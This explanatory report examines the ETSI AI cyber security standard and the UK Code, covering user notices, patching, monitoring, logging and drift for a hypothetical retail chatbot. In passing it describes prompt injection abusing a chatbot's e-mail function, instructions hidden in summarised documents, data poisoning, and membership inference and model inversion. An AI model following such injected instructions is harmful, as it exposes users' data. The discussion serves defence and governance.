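# Security duties after an AI system is released: informing users, monitoring in service, and disposing of data and models

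## What still needs securing after an AI system is released

After an AI system goes live, the organisations that make and run it still have to tell people how it handles their data, fix faults, watch for attacks and odd behaviour, and delete data and models safely when they shut it down. The central text on these duties is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a 16-page European standard numbered EN 304 223. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a not-for-profit organisation and one of three bodies that the European Union officially recognises as makers of European standards. When it announced the standard in January, ETSI (2026) described it as a baseline for systems intended for real-world use, including generative AI. The standard does not cover systems that academics build purely for research. It also leaves out ethics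 and bias, because it deals with cyber security in a fairly narrow sense, which means keeping attackers out, data confidential and the system working as intended.

### One chatbot, from release to shutdown

A retailer that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds might rent a large language model from a supplier instead of training its own. The retailer writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), connects the chatbot to its order database and puts it on its website. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the companion to the standard, also uses a company's customer chatbot as an example, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026).

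ETSI calls the supplier the Developer, its term for whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system. The retailer is the System Operator, or operator, because it embeds the model in its own business and keeps it running. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the voluntary code from which the ETSI standard was developed, defined operators only by embedding and deployment. ETSI added responsibility for ongoing maintenance, so a contractor the retailer hires to maintain the chatbot a year later is also an operator.

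One organisation can hold several roles. If the retailer trains the supplier's model further on its own customer conversations (fine-tuning), it is adapting a model and becomes a Developer as well. The definition is less clear on whether writing a system prompt counts as adapting a system. The UK government's worked examples suggest that it doesn't, since they class an organisation that only uses third-party AI components as likely to be only an operator. Under the same examples, a firm that sells models without developing or deploying them is probably outside the UK Code, which leaves part of the supply chain uncovered.

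The Data Custodian is whoever controls the permissions and integrity of the data that the system uses. The chatbot has at least two Data Custodians, the retailer for its order records and the supplier for its training data. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that the draft of the UK Code used "data controller", but respondents objected that the phrase already has a meaning in data protection law. End-users are the customers who type questions into the chatbot, and the retailer's own staff if they use it.

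The remaining group, Affected Entities, covers people and technologies that the system may affect indirectly, without necessarily interacting with it. Examples would be a gift recipient whose address is in the order database and a courier's booking software that acts on the chatbot's output. ETSI defines the group as those "not directly affected" by AI systems, which taken literally would include nearly everyone. The government's account of the consultation makes the intention clearer. Respondents had pointed out that the term "end-user" left out consumers and technologies that an AI system affects.

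Six months after release, the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. By then the chatbot has collected thousands of conversations, some containing addresses and payment disputes, and the retailer has fine-tuned a version of the model on the better ones. Somebody publishes a trick for getting chatbots of this type to reveal other customers' orders. After three years the retailer moves to a different supplier and switches the chatbot off, but the conversations, the fine-tuned model, the system prompt and the backups are still on somebody's servers.

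### Why controls applied while building are not enough

The retailer and its supplier could have tested thoroughly before release and still faced every one of these problems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had worked out most of the reasons by the time it published *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022).

Testers can only test for attacks they know about. The NCSC held that complete security against adversaries will never be possible, because new techniques appear regularly and existing defences have significant limits. ETSI likewise warns in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after Developers and operators have applied their controls. A clean test result on release day therefore covers only the attacks known that day. The retailer needs a way to hear about the order-revealing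 trick when it comes out and to respond to it.

Poisoned training data is a worse version of the problem, because the attack may already be inside the model at release. In data poisoning, an attacker puts malicious material into a model's training data, for example by planting it on web pages that a Developer is likely to collect. ETSI assumes that Developers will usually discover this after training, if at all. It therefore has them record, while building the model, where their public training data came from, preferably down to the web address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a certain site carried poisoned pages, the Developer can look up whether those pages went into its model. The retailer has no such record and depends on its supplier to check.

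The data that people create by using the system also needs securing. Operators log what customers tell chatbots, partly for security reasons, and those logs are a new store of sensitive material that no review before release could have examined. They become riskier still if they feed back into training. The NCSC cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016, as a system that learned from unmonitored conversations and suffered from malicious input as a result. It advises treating data collected in service with the same suspicion as data gathered during development, and asking in particular whether it comes from trusted users or from anyone at all. A public chatbot on a shopping site takes input from anyone.

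Suppliers also change their models. The NCSC considers a retrained model to be a new model that may give quite different results, particularly near the limits of what the old one did well. The tests the retailer ran on the earlier version are therefore no longer a good guide to how the model will handle an unusual refund request or a customer who writes in a mixture of two languages. When ETSI (2026) launched TS 104 008, a separate specification for automated and continuous checking of AI systems, it similarly concluded that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that keep changing through updates and retraining.

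Even if the supplier leaves the model unchanged, its error rate gradually rises as the retailer adds products and customers ask about things nobody anticipated. This is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour. The NCSC warns that operators can't rely on the model itself to detect drift, so someone has to measure its errors from outside.

The last reason is that a model can still expose its training data after the system is shut down. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves, can retain some of that data in a recoverable form, which researchers call memorisation. The NCSC names two attacks that exploit what a model has learned. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs sensitive features of the data from the model's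 outputs. The NCSC concludes that a model is a representation of its training data and that its owner should decommission it, meaning take it out of service for good, by the same process as the data. If that is right, when the retailer deletes the conversations it used to fine-tune its model, it must also delete the fine-tuned weights or keep them under the same protection the conversations had.

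Deleting everything at once can also be a mistake. The NCSC asks owners to consider how long they might need to explain or defend decisions based on a system's output, and whether the logs, weights or training data would be enough to do so. Some logs are worth keeping, for example, because a customer might dispute a refused refund a year after the chatbot has been retired.

These arguments rest on expert reasoning rather than a count of incidents. The NCSC developed its principles by red teaming, or thinking through how an attacker would act, and applied this to a generic machine-learning workflow rather than a particular product. It also acknowledged that many academic defences are imperfect or untested outside research. The arguments are still plausible without much evidence, since it is hard to see how a Developer could patch an attack before anyone has invented it. Measurement is needed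 to find out how often each problem occurs in practice and how much data models retain.

### The five phases and the 13 principles

ETSI divides an AI system's life into five phases and groups 13 principles under them. Each principle contains numbered rules, which ETSI calls provisions, and there are 72 in all. Some provisions are requirements, which use "shall", and the rest are recommendations, which use "should". The last column below gives the number of provisions that contain at least one "shall".

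| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 | 22 |
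| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain security updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose properly of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Principles 10 to 13 cover the period after release, which may be by far the longest part of a system's life. They contain 15 of the 72 provisions, about a fifth. Some earlier provisions also apply after release. For instance, operators must maintain incident and recovery plans and tell End-users about model updates beforehand. Still, the standard focuses mainly on building systems. Maintenance is also the phase with the largest share of provisions that are recommendations rather than requirements. For example, operators must keep logs, but the standard only recommends that they analyse them.

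The difference between "shall" and "should" matters to anyone who claims to follow the standard. The UK government's code uses the verbs in the same way, and the government expects anyone who wants to adhere to it to meet at least all the "shall" requirements. A "should" leaves room to decide otherwise. ETSI uses "must" in its own documents only when quoting someone else.

### Where the standard came from and what force it has

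EN 304 223 is voluntary, so the "shall" applies only to organisations that have adopted the standard. It binds the retailer if a law or contract requires compliance. A contract is probably the more likely route for now, and ETSI encourages it by recommending that Developers and operators who work with outside providers make sure those providers also follow the standard.

Its history explains some of this softness and why the end-of-life rules are so short. The NCSC's principles of August 2022 already had an end-of-life part, with advice on decommissioning and on recording a model's expected lifespan from the start. The NCSC presented the principles as context for decision-makers and said they were not a checklist. In November 2023 it followed them with the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 19 international partners endorsed.

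The UK government's draft code, which was open for consultation from May to August 2024, had 12 principles, none of which covered end of life. A minority of respondents pointed this out, and the government added Principle 13 in response. It also cited its support for a Council of Europe declaration, which draws on a definition of the AI lifecycle that can include end of life, and its wish to stay in line with other international efforts. Principle 13 may have only two provisions because it was added after the other 12 principles had been through public comment.

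The government published the finished Code on 31 January 2025 and took it to ETSI. A minority of respondents had wanted the requirements made mandatory immediately, but the government declined and worked towards an international standard instead. ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, which kept the same 13 principles and was announced that April (ETSI, 2025). It then put the text through the approval procedure for a full European Standard, with comments from the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries, and adopted it on 8 December 2025.

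The new status affects national standards bodies more than companies. These bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Slovenia's edition of ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) came out on 6 January. The new status does not make the standard law. ETSI describes the standard as positioned to support the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act, but the standards that are to underpin the Act come from a committee of CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards bodies.

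The UK government promised to update its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to mirror ETSI's standard. In its notice *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, expected the update soon. On 19 May 2026, however, the Code's web page still listed only the original publication of January 2025. The delay probably does little harm, because the two texts agree closely.

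The other gap is in how to check that a system complies with ETSI's standard, which leaves this to a separate document, TS 104 216. In January 2026 techUK reported that ETSI was still developing that document, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Without it, a retailer that asks its supplier for proof of compliance has no ETSI test to judge the answer by.

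## What the standards require operators to tell users and others

The ETSI standard contains nine provisions on what a retailer that adopts it has to tell its customers. Five are in Principle 10. The other four are easy to miss because they come under principles on threats, human responsibility and the supply chain.

| Provision | Who informs or helps whom | About what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
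| 5.3.1-1 | Operator to End-users; outside Developer to operator | Where and how the End-users' data is used, accessed and stored | Requirement |
| 5.3.1-2 | Operator to End-users; outside Developer to operator | Use, management, integration and configuration | Requirement |
| 5.3.1-2.1 | Operator to End-users | Appropriate use, limitations and failure modes | Requirement |
| 5.3.1-2.2 | Operator to End-users | Security-relevant updates | Requirement |
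| 5.3.1-3 | Developer and operator to End-users and Affected Entities | Support during and after an incident | Recommendation |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developer to operator, then operator to End-users | Threats the Developer cannot resolve | Requirement, with the level of detail only recommended |
| 5.1.4-5 | Developer and operator to End-users | Prohibited uses | Recommendation |
| 5.2.3-2.2 | Operator to End-users | Reasons for using poorly documented or poorly secured components | Requirement |
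| 5.2.3-4 | Operator to End-users | A coming model update | Requirement |

ETSI's guide to the standard applies each provision to four imaginary systems: a chatbot that an organisation builds on a rented language model, a fraud-detection system that a mid-size software company trains and hosts, a platform that sells access to a large model, and an open-access model for legal work whose small developer earns its income from support contracts. Sotiropoulos had used the same four cases in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned. The examples are illustrations, and an organisation can meet a provision in other ways.

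### Data, guidance and known limits

Provision 5.3.1-1 requires operators to tell End-users where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored. ETSI gives retraining and review by employees or partners as examples. The retailer should therefore tell its customers that it keeps their conversations, that staff may read them and that it fine-tunes a model on the better ones. If the supplier also keeps copies, it must tell the retailer.

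For a chatbot, ETSI suggests a downloadable PDF outlining how the operator logs, uses and monitors conversations. The fraud-detection company would use its end-user agreement and privacy policy to explain how customer data feeds into continuous retraining, what protections apply, such as anonymisation, and in which regions it stores the data. The example for the large-model platform unfortunately repeats this text word for word, although a platform also has to consider its customers' customers. The shoppers who type into the retailer's chatbot, for example, probably never see the platform's privacy policy.

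Several of these provisions call for information "in an accessible way". ETSI mostly takes this to mean accessible to people with disabilities, and its examples repeatedly mention screen readers, accessible PDFs and version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. This is useful, but a document can meet those guidelines and still be long and written in legal language. Surveys are a better way than standards to find out whether people read and understand such notices.

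The next provision, 5.3.1-2, requires guidance on using, managing, integrating and configuring the system. The term End-user is so broad that the same guidance may not suit everyone it covers. The guide's chatbot example is internal documentation about encryption, access control and the safe storage of passwords and keys, which suits the retailer's IT staff but not shoppers, who have nothing to configure. In the platform example, which is more concrete, the guidance is for customers to connect with read-only permissions where they can and to encrypt the connection.

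Under 5.3.1-2.1, guidance must also cover the system's limitations and likely failures. The chatbot's operator would tell users that the system can struggle with complex or ambiguous questions and that they should turn to a person when the stakes are high. The fraud-detection company would warn that predictions may be less accurate in unusual market conditions. The platform would explain that language models produce plausible but false statements, and that the same tendency can create security holes in generated code. The legal model's developer would disclose that the model does poorly on finance. These warnings are specific enough for users to act on, unlike a general warning that "AI can make mistakes."

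### Security updates and incidents

Operators must proactively tell End-users about security-relevant updates and explain them clearly. In one example from ETSI's guide, an attacker uses prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that it follows as if it were an instruction, to abuse the e-mail function of an organisation's chatbot. The organisation switches the function off and tells its staff that it has done so and why. In another example, a patch stops a hiring chatbot from accepting Word documents, to block a type of attack, and internal users again get a notice. The guide doesn't mention notifying job applicants, who would presumably also need to know that they can no longer send Word documents.

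In the e-mail example, the standard requires the operator to tell staff that the feature is gone, but only recommends helping them deal with whatever the attacker sent from it. Under that recommendation, provision 5.3.1-3, Developers and operators should support End-users and Affected Entities during and after a cyber security incident to contain and limit the harm. They should also document the process and agree it in contracts with End-users. No provision in Principle 10 plainly requires an operator to tell anyone that an incident has happened. Another principle requires operators to have an incident management plan, but ETSI doesn't require the plan to include a notice to users. An operator could therefore meet every requirement in the standard without telling anyone about a breach, although a statute might require it to do so.

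ETSI would have operators who follow the recommendation make sure they can call on the right experts. If users report biased or inappropriate answers, someone who understands language models should find out whether the cause was a model update, a hostile input or a faulty configuration. After a surge of false fraud alerts, the company would bring in people who know SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating which factors influenced a model's decision, and help clients adjust their alert thresholds. The small developer of the legal model can't employ such experts, so it would rely on volunteers and publish its advice on a wiki and mailing lists.

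For an ordinary shopper, "agreed in contracts" means accepting terms and conditions that the retailer wrote, whereas a bank that buys fraud detection can negotiate response times and named contacts. The recommendation probably helps customers most when they would have asked for such terms anyway.

### Notices filed under other principles

When a Developer identifies a threat that has no fix, the operator must be told so that it can reassess its own system, and it must then tell End-users (5.1.3-2). ETSI recommends that the notice describe the risk and its possible impact in detail and include steps the recipient can take. The guide's chatbot example is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the chatbot will later summarise. After learning of the risk, the operator adds checks on incoming PDFs.

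Telling End-users about prohibited uses is only a recommendation (5.1.4-5), but ETSI's examples show why it matters for security. A chatbot that summarises documents would remind staff at the start of each conversation not to upload classified internal files, because a model might memorise and leak them. The fraud-detection company finds that its system could also track a person's spending habits without consent, so it forbids that use, trains staff on the ban and audits compliance. The legal model's licence bans phishing and misinformation campaigns, though this will deter criminals less than law firms.

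An operator that uses components that are "not well-documented or secured" must be able to justify the choice in writing and must share that documentation with End-users. In the guide's example, the fraud-detection company finds a model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any rival but has no documentation, and its developer can't supply any. The company adopts it anyway, tries it first on low-risk cases, and tells the users in the trial why it chose the model and what precautions it took. Such disclosure seems reasonable between a software company and its business clients, but a retailer seems less likely to tell every user of its chatbot that part of it is poorly secured.

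Operators must also tell End-users before they update a model (5.2.3-4), but the standard sets no notice period. In its guide, ETSI suggests at least a month's notice and a preview of at least a month so that users can test the new version. A month suits a bank that has tuned its procedures to one version of a fraud model, but it would be far too long if the new model fixes a flaw that lets strangers read other customers' orders. The standard can be read to allow notice five minutes before the change, and in an emergency that is probably the right reading.

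### Where the information can stop

The retailer can pass on only what it knows, and much of that has to come from the supplier. ETSI requires the Developer to inform the operator, and the operator to inform the End-user, about data handling, guidance on use and unresolved threats. For other information, the Developer's duties to the operator are weaker. Developers *should* give operators the findings of their security tests and their documentation, which *should* cover limitations, failure modes, safeguards and how long data is kept. They *can* also share a log of changes to system prompts, but this is optional.

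The retailer, though, *must* tell its customers about limitations and failure modes. It could argue that the supplier has to give it this information anyway, since Principle 10 obliges outside Developers to provide "all necessary information" to help with guidance. The supplier could answer that the provision that mentions failure modes is a recommendation. I think most readers would agree that the retailer has the stronger argument, but it would be safer settling the point in the contract.

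The requirements have a bigger gap for model updates. The retailer must warn customers before a model changes, but no provision requires the supplier to warn the retailer first. Developers must notify operators of security updates. For other changes, ETSI only recommends that developers help operators evaluate the new model, for example by offering previews or keeping the old version available. A supplier that replaces the model without warning therefore puts the retailer in breach of its duty to customers.

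Information can also reach the operator but not End-users. In ETSI's guide, the chatbot and fraud-detection examples for unresolved threats both end once the operator knows about the threat and has added its own defences. The provision they illustrate also requires notice to End-users, so a reader who copied the examples would fall short of the standard.

Developers of open-access models have the weakest link to their users, because they often don't know who has downloaded the model. They post notices in a changelog, a mailing list and a "readme" file. Sotiropoulos imagines a law firm that combines such a model with its confidential casework. The firm's lawyers would learn about a newly found weakness only if somebody at the firm read the mailing list.

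### What the government changed after consultation

The chain from Developer to operator to End-user came partly from the 2024 consultation. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published that May, contained a draft code that covered the same topics as the final standard, but in which Developers owed most of these duties directly to End-users.

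Of the 101 people and organisations that answered the question on Principle 10, 87% supported including it and 7% did not. According to the UK government, several respondents had interpreted the data provision in different ways, so it rewrote the text and set separate requirements for Developers and operators. Separate requirements suit the retailer's chatbot, because shoppers deal with the retailer and may not know that the supplier exists. The international guidelines of November 2023 were written for a similar audience, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) describes as primarily providers that use hosted models or connect to outside ones.

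Some duties are stricter than in the draft. Providing guidance on secure use, and on limitations and failure modes, changed from a "should" to a "shall" because respondents asked for it. The requirement to give notice before a model update is new. Operators must now share their reasons for using a poorly documented component, whereas the draft only required Developers to be prepared to share them.

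The final text also omits other duties DSIT had wanted, including one for Developers to tell End-users, where possible, which aspects of security were the End-users' own responsibility. The government's only explanation is that it rephrased the passage for clarity. This seems a real loss for business customers of a large-model platform, who need to know whether they or the platform must guard against, say, a stolen access key.

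The provision on incident support changed in a way that the government may not have intended. The draft recommended that Developers support End-users and operators. The final version recommends that Developers and operators support End-users and Affected Entities, but it no longer lists operators among those who receive support. When someone uses the order-revealing trick on the retailer's chatbot, the retailer will badly need its supplier's help, which this provision doesn't recommend that the supplier give.

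The draft required Developers to inform End-users of additional model functionality and let them opt out. As a concession to open-source developers, the UK government replaced this with the notice about security-relevant updates, after hearing that the original requirement would be difficult to implement in an open-source environment. A developer can't offer an opt-out to people who have already downloaded a model and are running it on their own machines.

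The government dropped the opt-out for everybody, including companies that host their own models and could add a switch fairly easily. It could have made a narrower exemption, since the Code already acknowledges that some Developer provisions are less applicable to open-source models. Telling users before a model update partly makes up for the lost opt-out, but it gives them no choice. It also doesn't clearly cover a retailer that keeps the same model but lets it do something new, such as issue refunds.

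### Whether to announce a weakness that nobody can fix

An obvious objection to the duty to tell End-users about unresolved threats is that it would also tell attackers where the system is weak. Anyone can open the retailer's chatbot, so attackers can read any notice given to its End-users.

Security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish flaws in ordinary software, and the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the organisation responsible, which gets time to repair it before the details become public. ETSI runs such a programme for flaws in its own documents. It also requires developers and operators to publish a clear policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. The ETSI guide recommends a toolkit from the NCSC for the chatbot, and ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard on vulnerability disclosure, for the fraud-detection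 system. The small developer of the legal model would publish a contact address and promise to respond within 48 hours.

Secrecy is useful while it gives Developers time to repair a flaw. After that, it mainly keeps users ignorant, because attackers may well find the flaw on their own. The notice duty applies to threats that Developers cannot resolve, so there is no repair to wait for.

This reply is only partly convincing. When a flaw in ordinary software is published, users can usually install a patch. Here they get no patch, so the value of the notice depends on whether they can protect themselves in some other way. Staff can reduce the risk of indirect prompt injection by not giving the chatbot documents from strangers, and warning them tells attackers nothing new, because the technique already appears in public lists of common attacks. But if a newly discovered sentence makes one particular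 chatbot reveal other people's orders, customers can do little except stop using the chatbot, and a notice that quoted the sentence would do harm.

In that second case, it makes sense for the supplier to tell the retailer everything at once, and for customers to hear what was at risk and what to do only after the retailer has disconnected the order database. The standard permits this, since it sets no deadline for the notice and a detailed description of a risk need not include working instructions for an attack. It does not let operators stay silent permanently because they think silence is safer. ETSI gives no advice on the order in which to tell people.

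DSIT's draft called for more openness. Developers who couldn't supply an update were to have ways of escalating the problem to the wider community, particularly customers and other Developers, and the draft suggested public bulletins. The final text instead calls for mechanisms and contingency plans to reduce the risk. The UK government said it had refined the provision to make expectations clearer, and didn't mention attackers. One drawback of the change is that a Developer with a flaw it can't fix no longer has to warn other Developers whose models may share it.

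### People who are affected but do not use the system

Affected Entities appear in the title of Principle 10 and in one of its five provisions, the recommendation on incident support, but no provision requires anyone to tell them anything.

The group is also loosely defined. The UK Code describes it as "not directly affected". Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier*, a legal briefing on the Code, corrects this to "only indirectly affected" without comment, but ETSI kept the original wording in the European standard.

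Suppose an attacker uses the retailer's chatbot to extract the home address of someone who was sent a birthday present. The retailer must have told the buyer, who is an End-user, how it handles the buyer's data. It did not have to give the recipient such a notice, because the recipient never used the chatbot. After the breach, ETSI recommends that the retailer support the recipient too, but through a process agreed in contracts with End-users, and the recipient has no contract. The retailer could promise in its terms with buyers that it will contact recipients after a breach. This would work, but it protects recipients only indirectly, through terms they will never see.

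The guide's examples make the group look even smaller. In its fraud-detection case, ETSI gives financial institutions as the example of affected entities and has the company help them interpret a surge of wrong predictions. But a bank that uses the system is an End-user on any ordinary reading. ETSI doesn't mention the cardholders, who are indirectly affected when the bank blocks their payments. The platform case has the same problem. It offers help to "affected users" after deepfake incidents, but the person shown in a deepfake may never have used the platform.

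There is a practical reason for leaving these people out, since operators often don't know who they are, and collecting contact details for everyone a system might affect would create another store of personal data to protect. This reason is persuasive for the person in the deepfake, but much less so for the gift recipient, whose name and address the retailer already holds, or for the courier firm whose booking software acts on the chatbot's output. Even without contact details, an operator could easily post a public notice. The nearest thing to a channel for outsiders is the published policy on reporting vulnerabilities, which lets affected people warn the operator but doesn't require the operator to warn them. Data protection law may still give some of them a right to be told.

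## What the standards require for updates and monitoring in service

If someone publishes a way to make a retailer's chatbot reveal other customers' orders, the retailer needs to fix the chatbot as well as notify users. Principle 11 of ETSI's standard covers fixes, and Principle 12 covers monitoring a system closely enough to know when it needs one. Principle 6, on infrastructure, contains the rules on vulnerability reports and incident plans, which also matter mostly after release.

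### Patches and who passes them on

Developers must provide security updates and patches "where possible" and notify operators, who must deliver the updates and patches to End-users (5.4.1-1). The standard sets no deadline for patches or minimum support period, so a supplier that takes five months to fix a serious flaw hasn't clearly broken the rule.

How updates reach users depends on the system. Shoppers using the retailer's chatbot get a fix as soon as the retailer or its supplier installs it on their own servers. People who have downloaded an open-access model must download the new version themselves, and its developer can't make them. In its guide, ETSI suggests patching the software packages around a chatbot weekly and e-mailing the fraud-detection company's customers before an update. The developer of the legal model would keep roughly to its monthly releases and post announcements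 on community forums. ETSI also favours automatic updates combined with regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works.

The standard leaves timing open, so buyers have to settle it themselves. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) based mainly on the ETSI standard, advises public bodies to ask whether a supplier has documented how often it issues patches. They should also ask whether the contract sets a time limit for the supplier to report incidents. A retailer could ask its supplier the same questions.

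### Why a flaw in a model is hard to patch

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, and nobody can reliably find and change only the weights that make the order-revealing trick work. This makes the flaw harder to fix than a bug in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually locate the faulty lines, replace them and check that the bug has gone.

Developers and operators therefore tend to work around the flaw. They can quickly install a filter that blocks suspicious inputs or outputs, but an attacker may get past it by rewording the request. They can remove a feature the attack depends on, as the organisation in the earlier example did when it switched off its chatbot's e-mail function, but users then lose that feature. Or the Developer can retrain the model on examples of the attack. Retraining changes the model itself, but it takes longer and requires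 testing the model again.

The retailer's best repair is probably outside the model. The trick works only if the chatbot can look up anybody's order. If the order database checks who has logged in and returns only that person's orders, the model can't reveal anyone else's, even if it follows the attacker's instructions. ETSI's design rules already require something close to this by limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its functions need. The same approach doesn't help when a model leaks training data it has memorised, because the model can reveal that data without querying a database.

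When Developers can't supply an update, they must have "mechanisms and contingency plans" to reduce the risk (5.4.1-1.1). All four examples in ETSI's guide concern old software that an organisation can't update, mostly for compatibility reasons. One organisation has an outdated chatbot tied to an old customer database, so it limits how many requests people can send and keeps more detailed logs. The fraud-detection company isolates an old version of its model from the rest of the network and monitors it for intrusions. Customers who have to keep using an old version of the legal model would run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage.

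These measures are sensible, but someone with an old chatbot could in principle upgrade it. Indirect prompt injection is a harder case because the newest version is also vulnerable, and the guide gives no example of that kind here. The provision also binds only Developers, although the operator often controls the network where any isolation would have to happen. Operators have a more general duty to apply controls to the risks they identify, and may take cost into account.

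### Retesting and preview access

Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security testing (5.4.1-2). This is a recommendation, although press accounts have called it a requirement. A Developer who does not follow it can still claim to meet the standard's requirements.

Other provisions narrow the gap. Developers must ensure that every model they release to operators or End-users has been security tested, and anyone who intends to use a released model must re-run evaluations on it. The supplier's replacement model seems to count as a released model, in which case both the supplier and the retailer must test it. The recommendation then matters most for changes that keep the model's name, such as a little extra training or a rewritten filter. ETSI doesn't define "major", so the supplier decides which of these changes need a full round of tests.

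In the guide's examples, the type of test depends on the change. When an organisation moves its chatbot to a new language model, it runs automated tests to check whether the chatbot's guardrails (the rules that limit its output) still work. The fraud-detection company tests its model against deliberately misleading inputs after a major retraining. The platform hires or assigns people to attack a new version that gives customers more ways to connect.

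Full retesting can delay an urgent fix. The retailer could disconnect the order database while the tests run, which would leave customers with a less useful chatbot for a few days.

Developers should help operators evaluate a new model, and the standard suggests beta tests and versioned APIs as ways to do this (5.4.1-3). An API is the connection through which the retailer's software sends questions to the model, and a versioned API lets the retailer keep using the old model while it tries the new one. In the guide, the platform runs a beta programme every quarter, and the legal model's developer gives early versions to vetted customers who sign confidentiality agreements.

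With that kind of access, the retailer could test both models on a few hundred old questions and all the attacks it knows about, and compare the answers before customers try the new model on real refund requests.

### Vulnerability reports and incident plans

Developers and operators must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4). According to ETSI's guide, the policy should include how soon the organisation will acknowledge a report and resolve the problem.

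With AI systems it can be unclear what to report under such a policy. A chatbot that reveals a stranger's address clearly has a vulnerability, but one that can be persuaded to promise a 90% refund might have a security flaw or just a badly written system prompt. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which collected practitioners' problems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records one participant asking where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a traditional vulnerability. The retailer could avoid the problem by accepting both kinds of report at one address and sorting them afterwards.

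Developers and operators must also create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5). The incident management plan sets out who does what during an attack or failure, and the recovery plan sets out how to get a working system back. For a chatbot that runs on a rented model, ETSI suggests preparing for the supplier's failure as well as for attacks. If the model goes down or becomes unreliable, the operator switches to a second supplier it has already connected, or to a smaller model on its own machines. If neither is available, the chatbot uses scripted replies.

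In the fraud-detection example, a 20% jump in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team finds skewed entries in recent training data, reverts to an earlier version of the model and adds stricter checks on new data. Reverting works only if the company still has an earlier version it can trust. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", but after data poisoning it may be hard to tell which state was good, since even the first version could have been poisoned. If a retailer rents its model, the supplier may also have retired the version the retailer wants to restore.

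NCSC-IE asks public bodies whether they have tested their rollback and shutdown mechanisms before launch, when a fault in them does the least harm. It also asks bodies that use open-source models how they would replace one if its makers withdrew it or an attacker compromised it.

### Logging is required, but reading the logs is not

Operators must log "system and user actions" to support compliance, incident investigations and vulnerability repairs (5.4.2-1). The rest of Principle 12 consists of recommendations. Operators should analyse their logs for anomalies, breaches and unwanted outputs. Both operators and developers should track performance over time and, where it would help security, monitor the system's internal states.

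An operator can therefore meet every requirement in Principle 12 by keeping logs that nobody reads until a customer complains. Investigators can still use those logs to find out whose orders leaked, but the logs do nothing to stop a leak in progress.

Under ETSI's guide, the chatbot's operator would log metadata about each exchange, such as its time, session number and response time. The guide advises against storing full prompts or responses unless the operator anonymises them or explicitly needs them for troubleshooting. The fraud-detection company would log access attempts, predictions and flagged transactions. The platform would log fine-tuning and deployments, and the legal model's developer would log who contributed which training data and when.

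Retention periods also differ. The chatbot's operator keeps its metadata for one year. The legal model's developer keeps its logs for six months so that its community can use them to find faults. The fraud-detection company keeps transaction logs for "X years", a placeholder for a period that depends on financial regulations, and the platform's period depends on its contracts, policies and regulators. Some statutes also set minimum periods. The guide doesn't explain why a year is right for a chatbot, and that figure is probably best read as an illustration.

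The guide suggests alerts for operators who analyse their logs. The chatbot's operator would get one when the number of failed queries passes a threshold, and the fraud-detection company would get one when its model suddenly flags an unusual number of transactions. A slower signal is the escalation rate, the share of conversations that a human has to take over. If it climbs from 5% to 9% over a few months, something has changed, even if no single conversation looks alarming.

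The guide's advice on drift is weaker. Its chatbot operator takes no action against drift because it doesn't train the model on users' prompts. But new products and new kinds of question cause drift even when the model stays the same. The guide's suggestion to use escalation rates to spot gradual degradation in the chatbot is better.

### Putting a number on drift

The population stability index is a common measure of drift in a system's inputs. The operator sorts inputs into bins and compares each bin's share of current traffic with its share in a reference period. If *a* is a bin's current share and *e* is its reference share, the index is the sum over all bins of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin can't cancel out a fall in another.

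Suppose 90% of the questions to the retailer's chatbot used to be about deliveries and 10% about refunds, and the split is now 80% to 20%. The delivery bin contributes (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.012. The refund bin contributes (0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.069. The index is the sum of the two, about 0.08.

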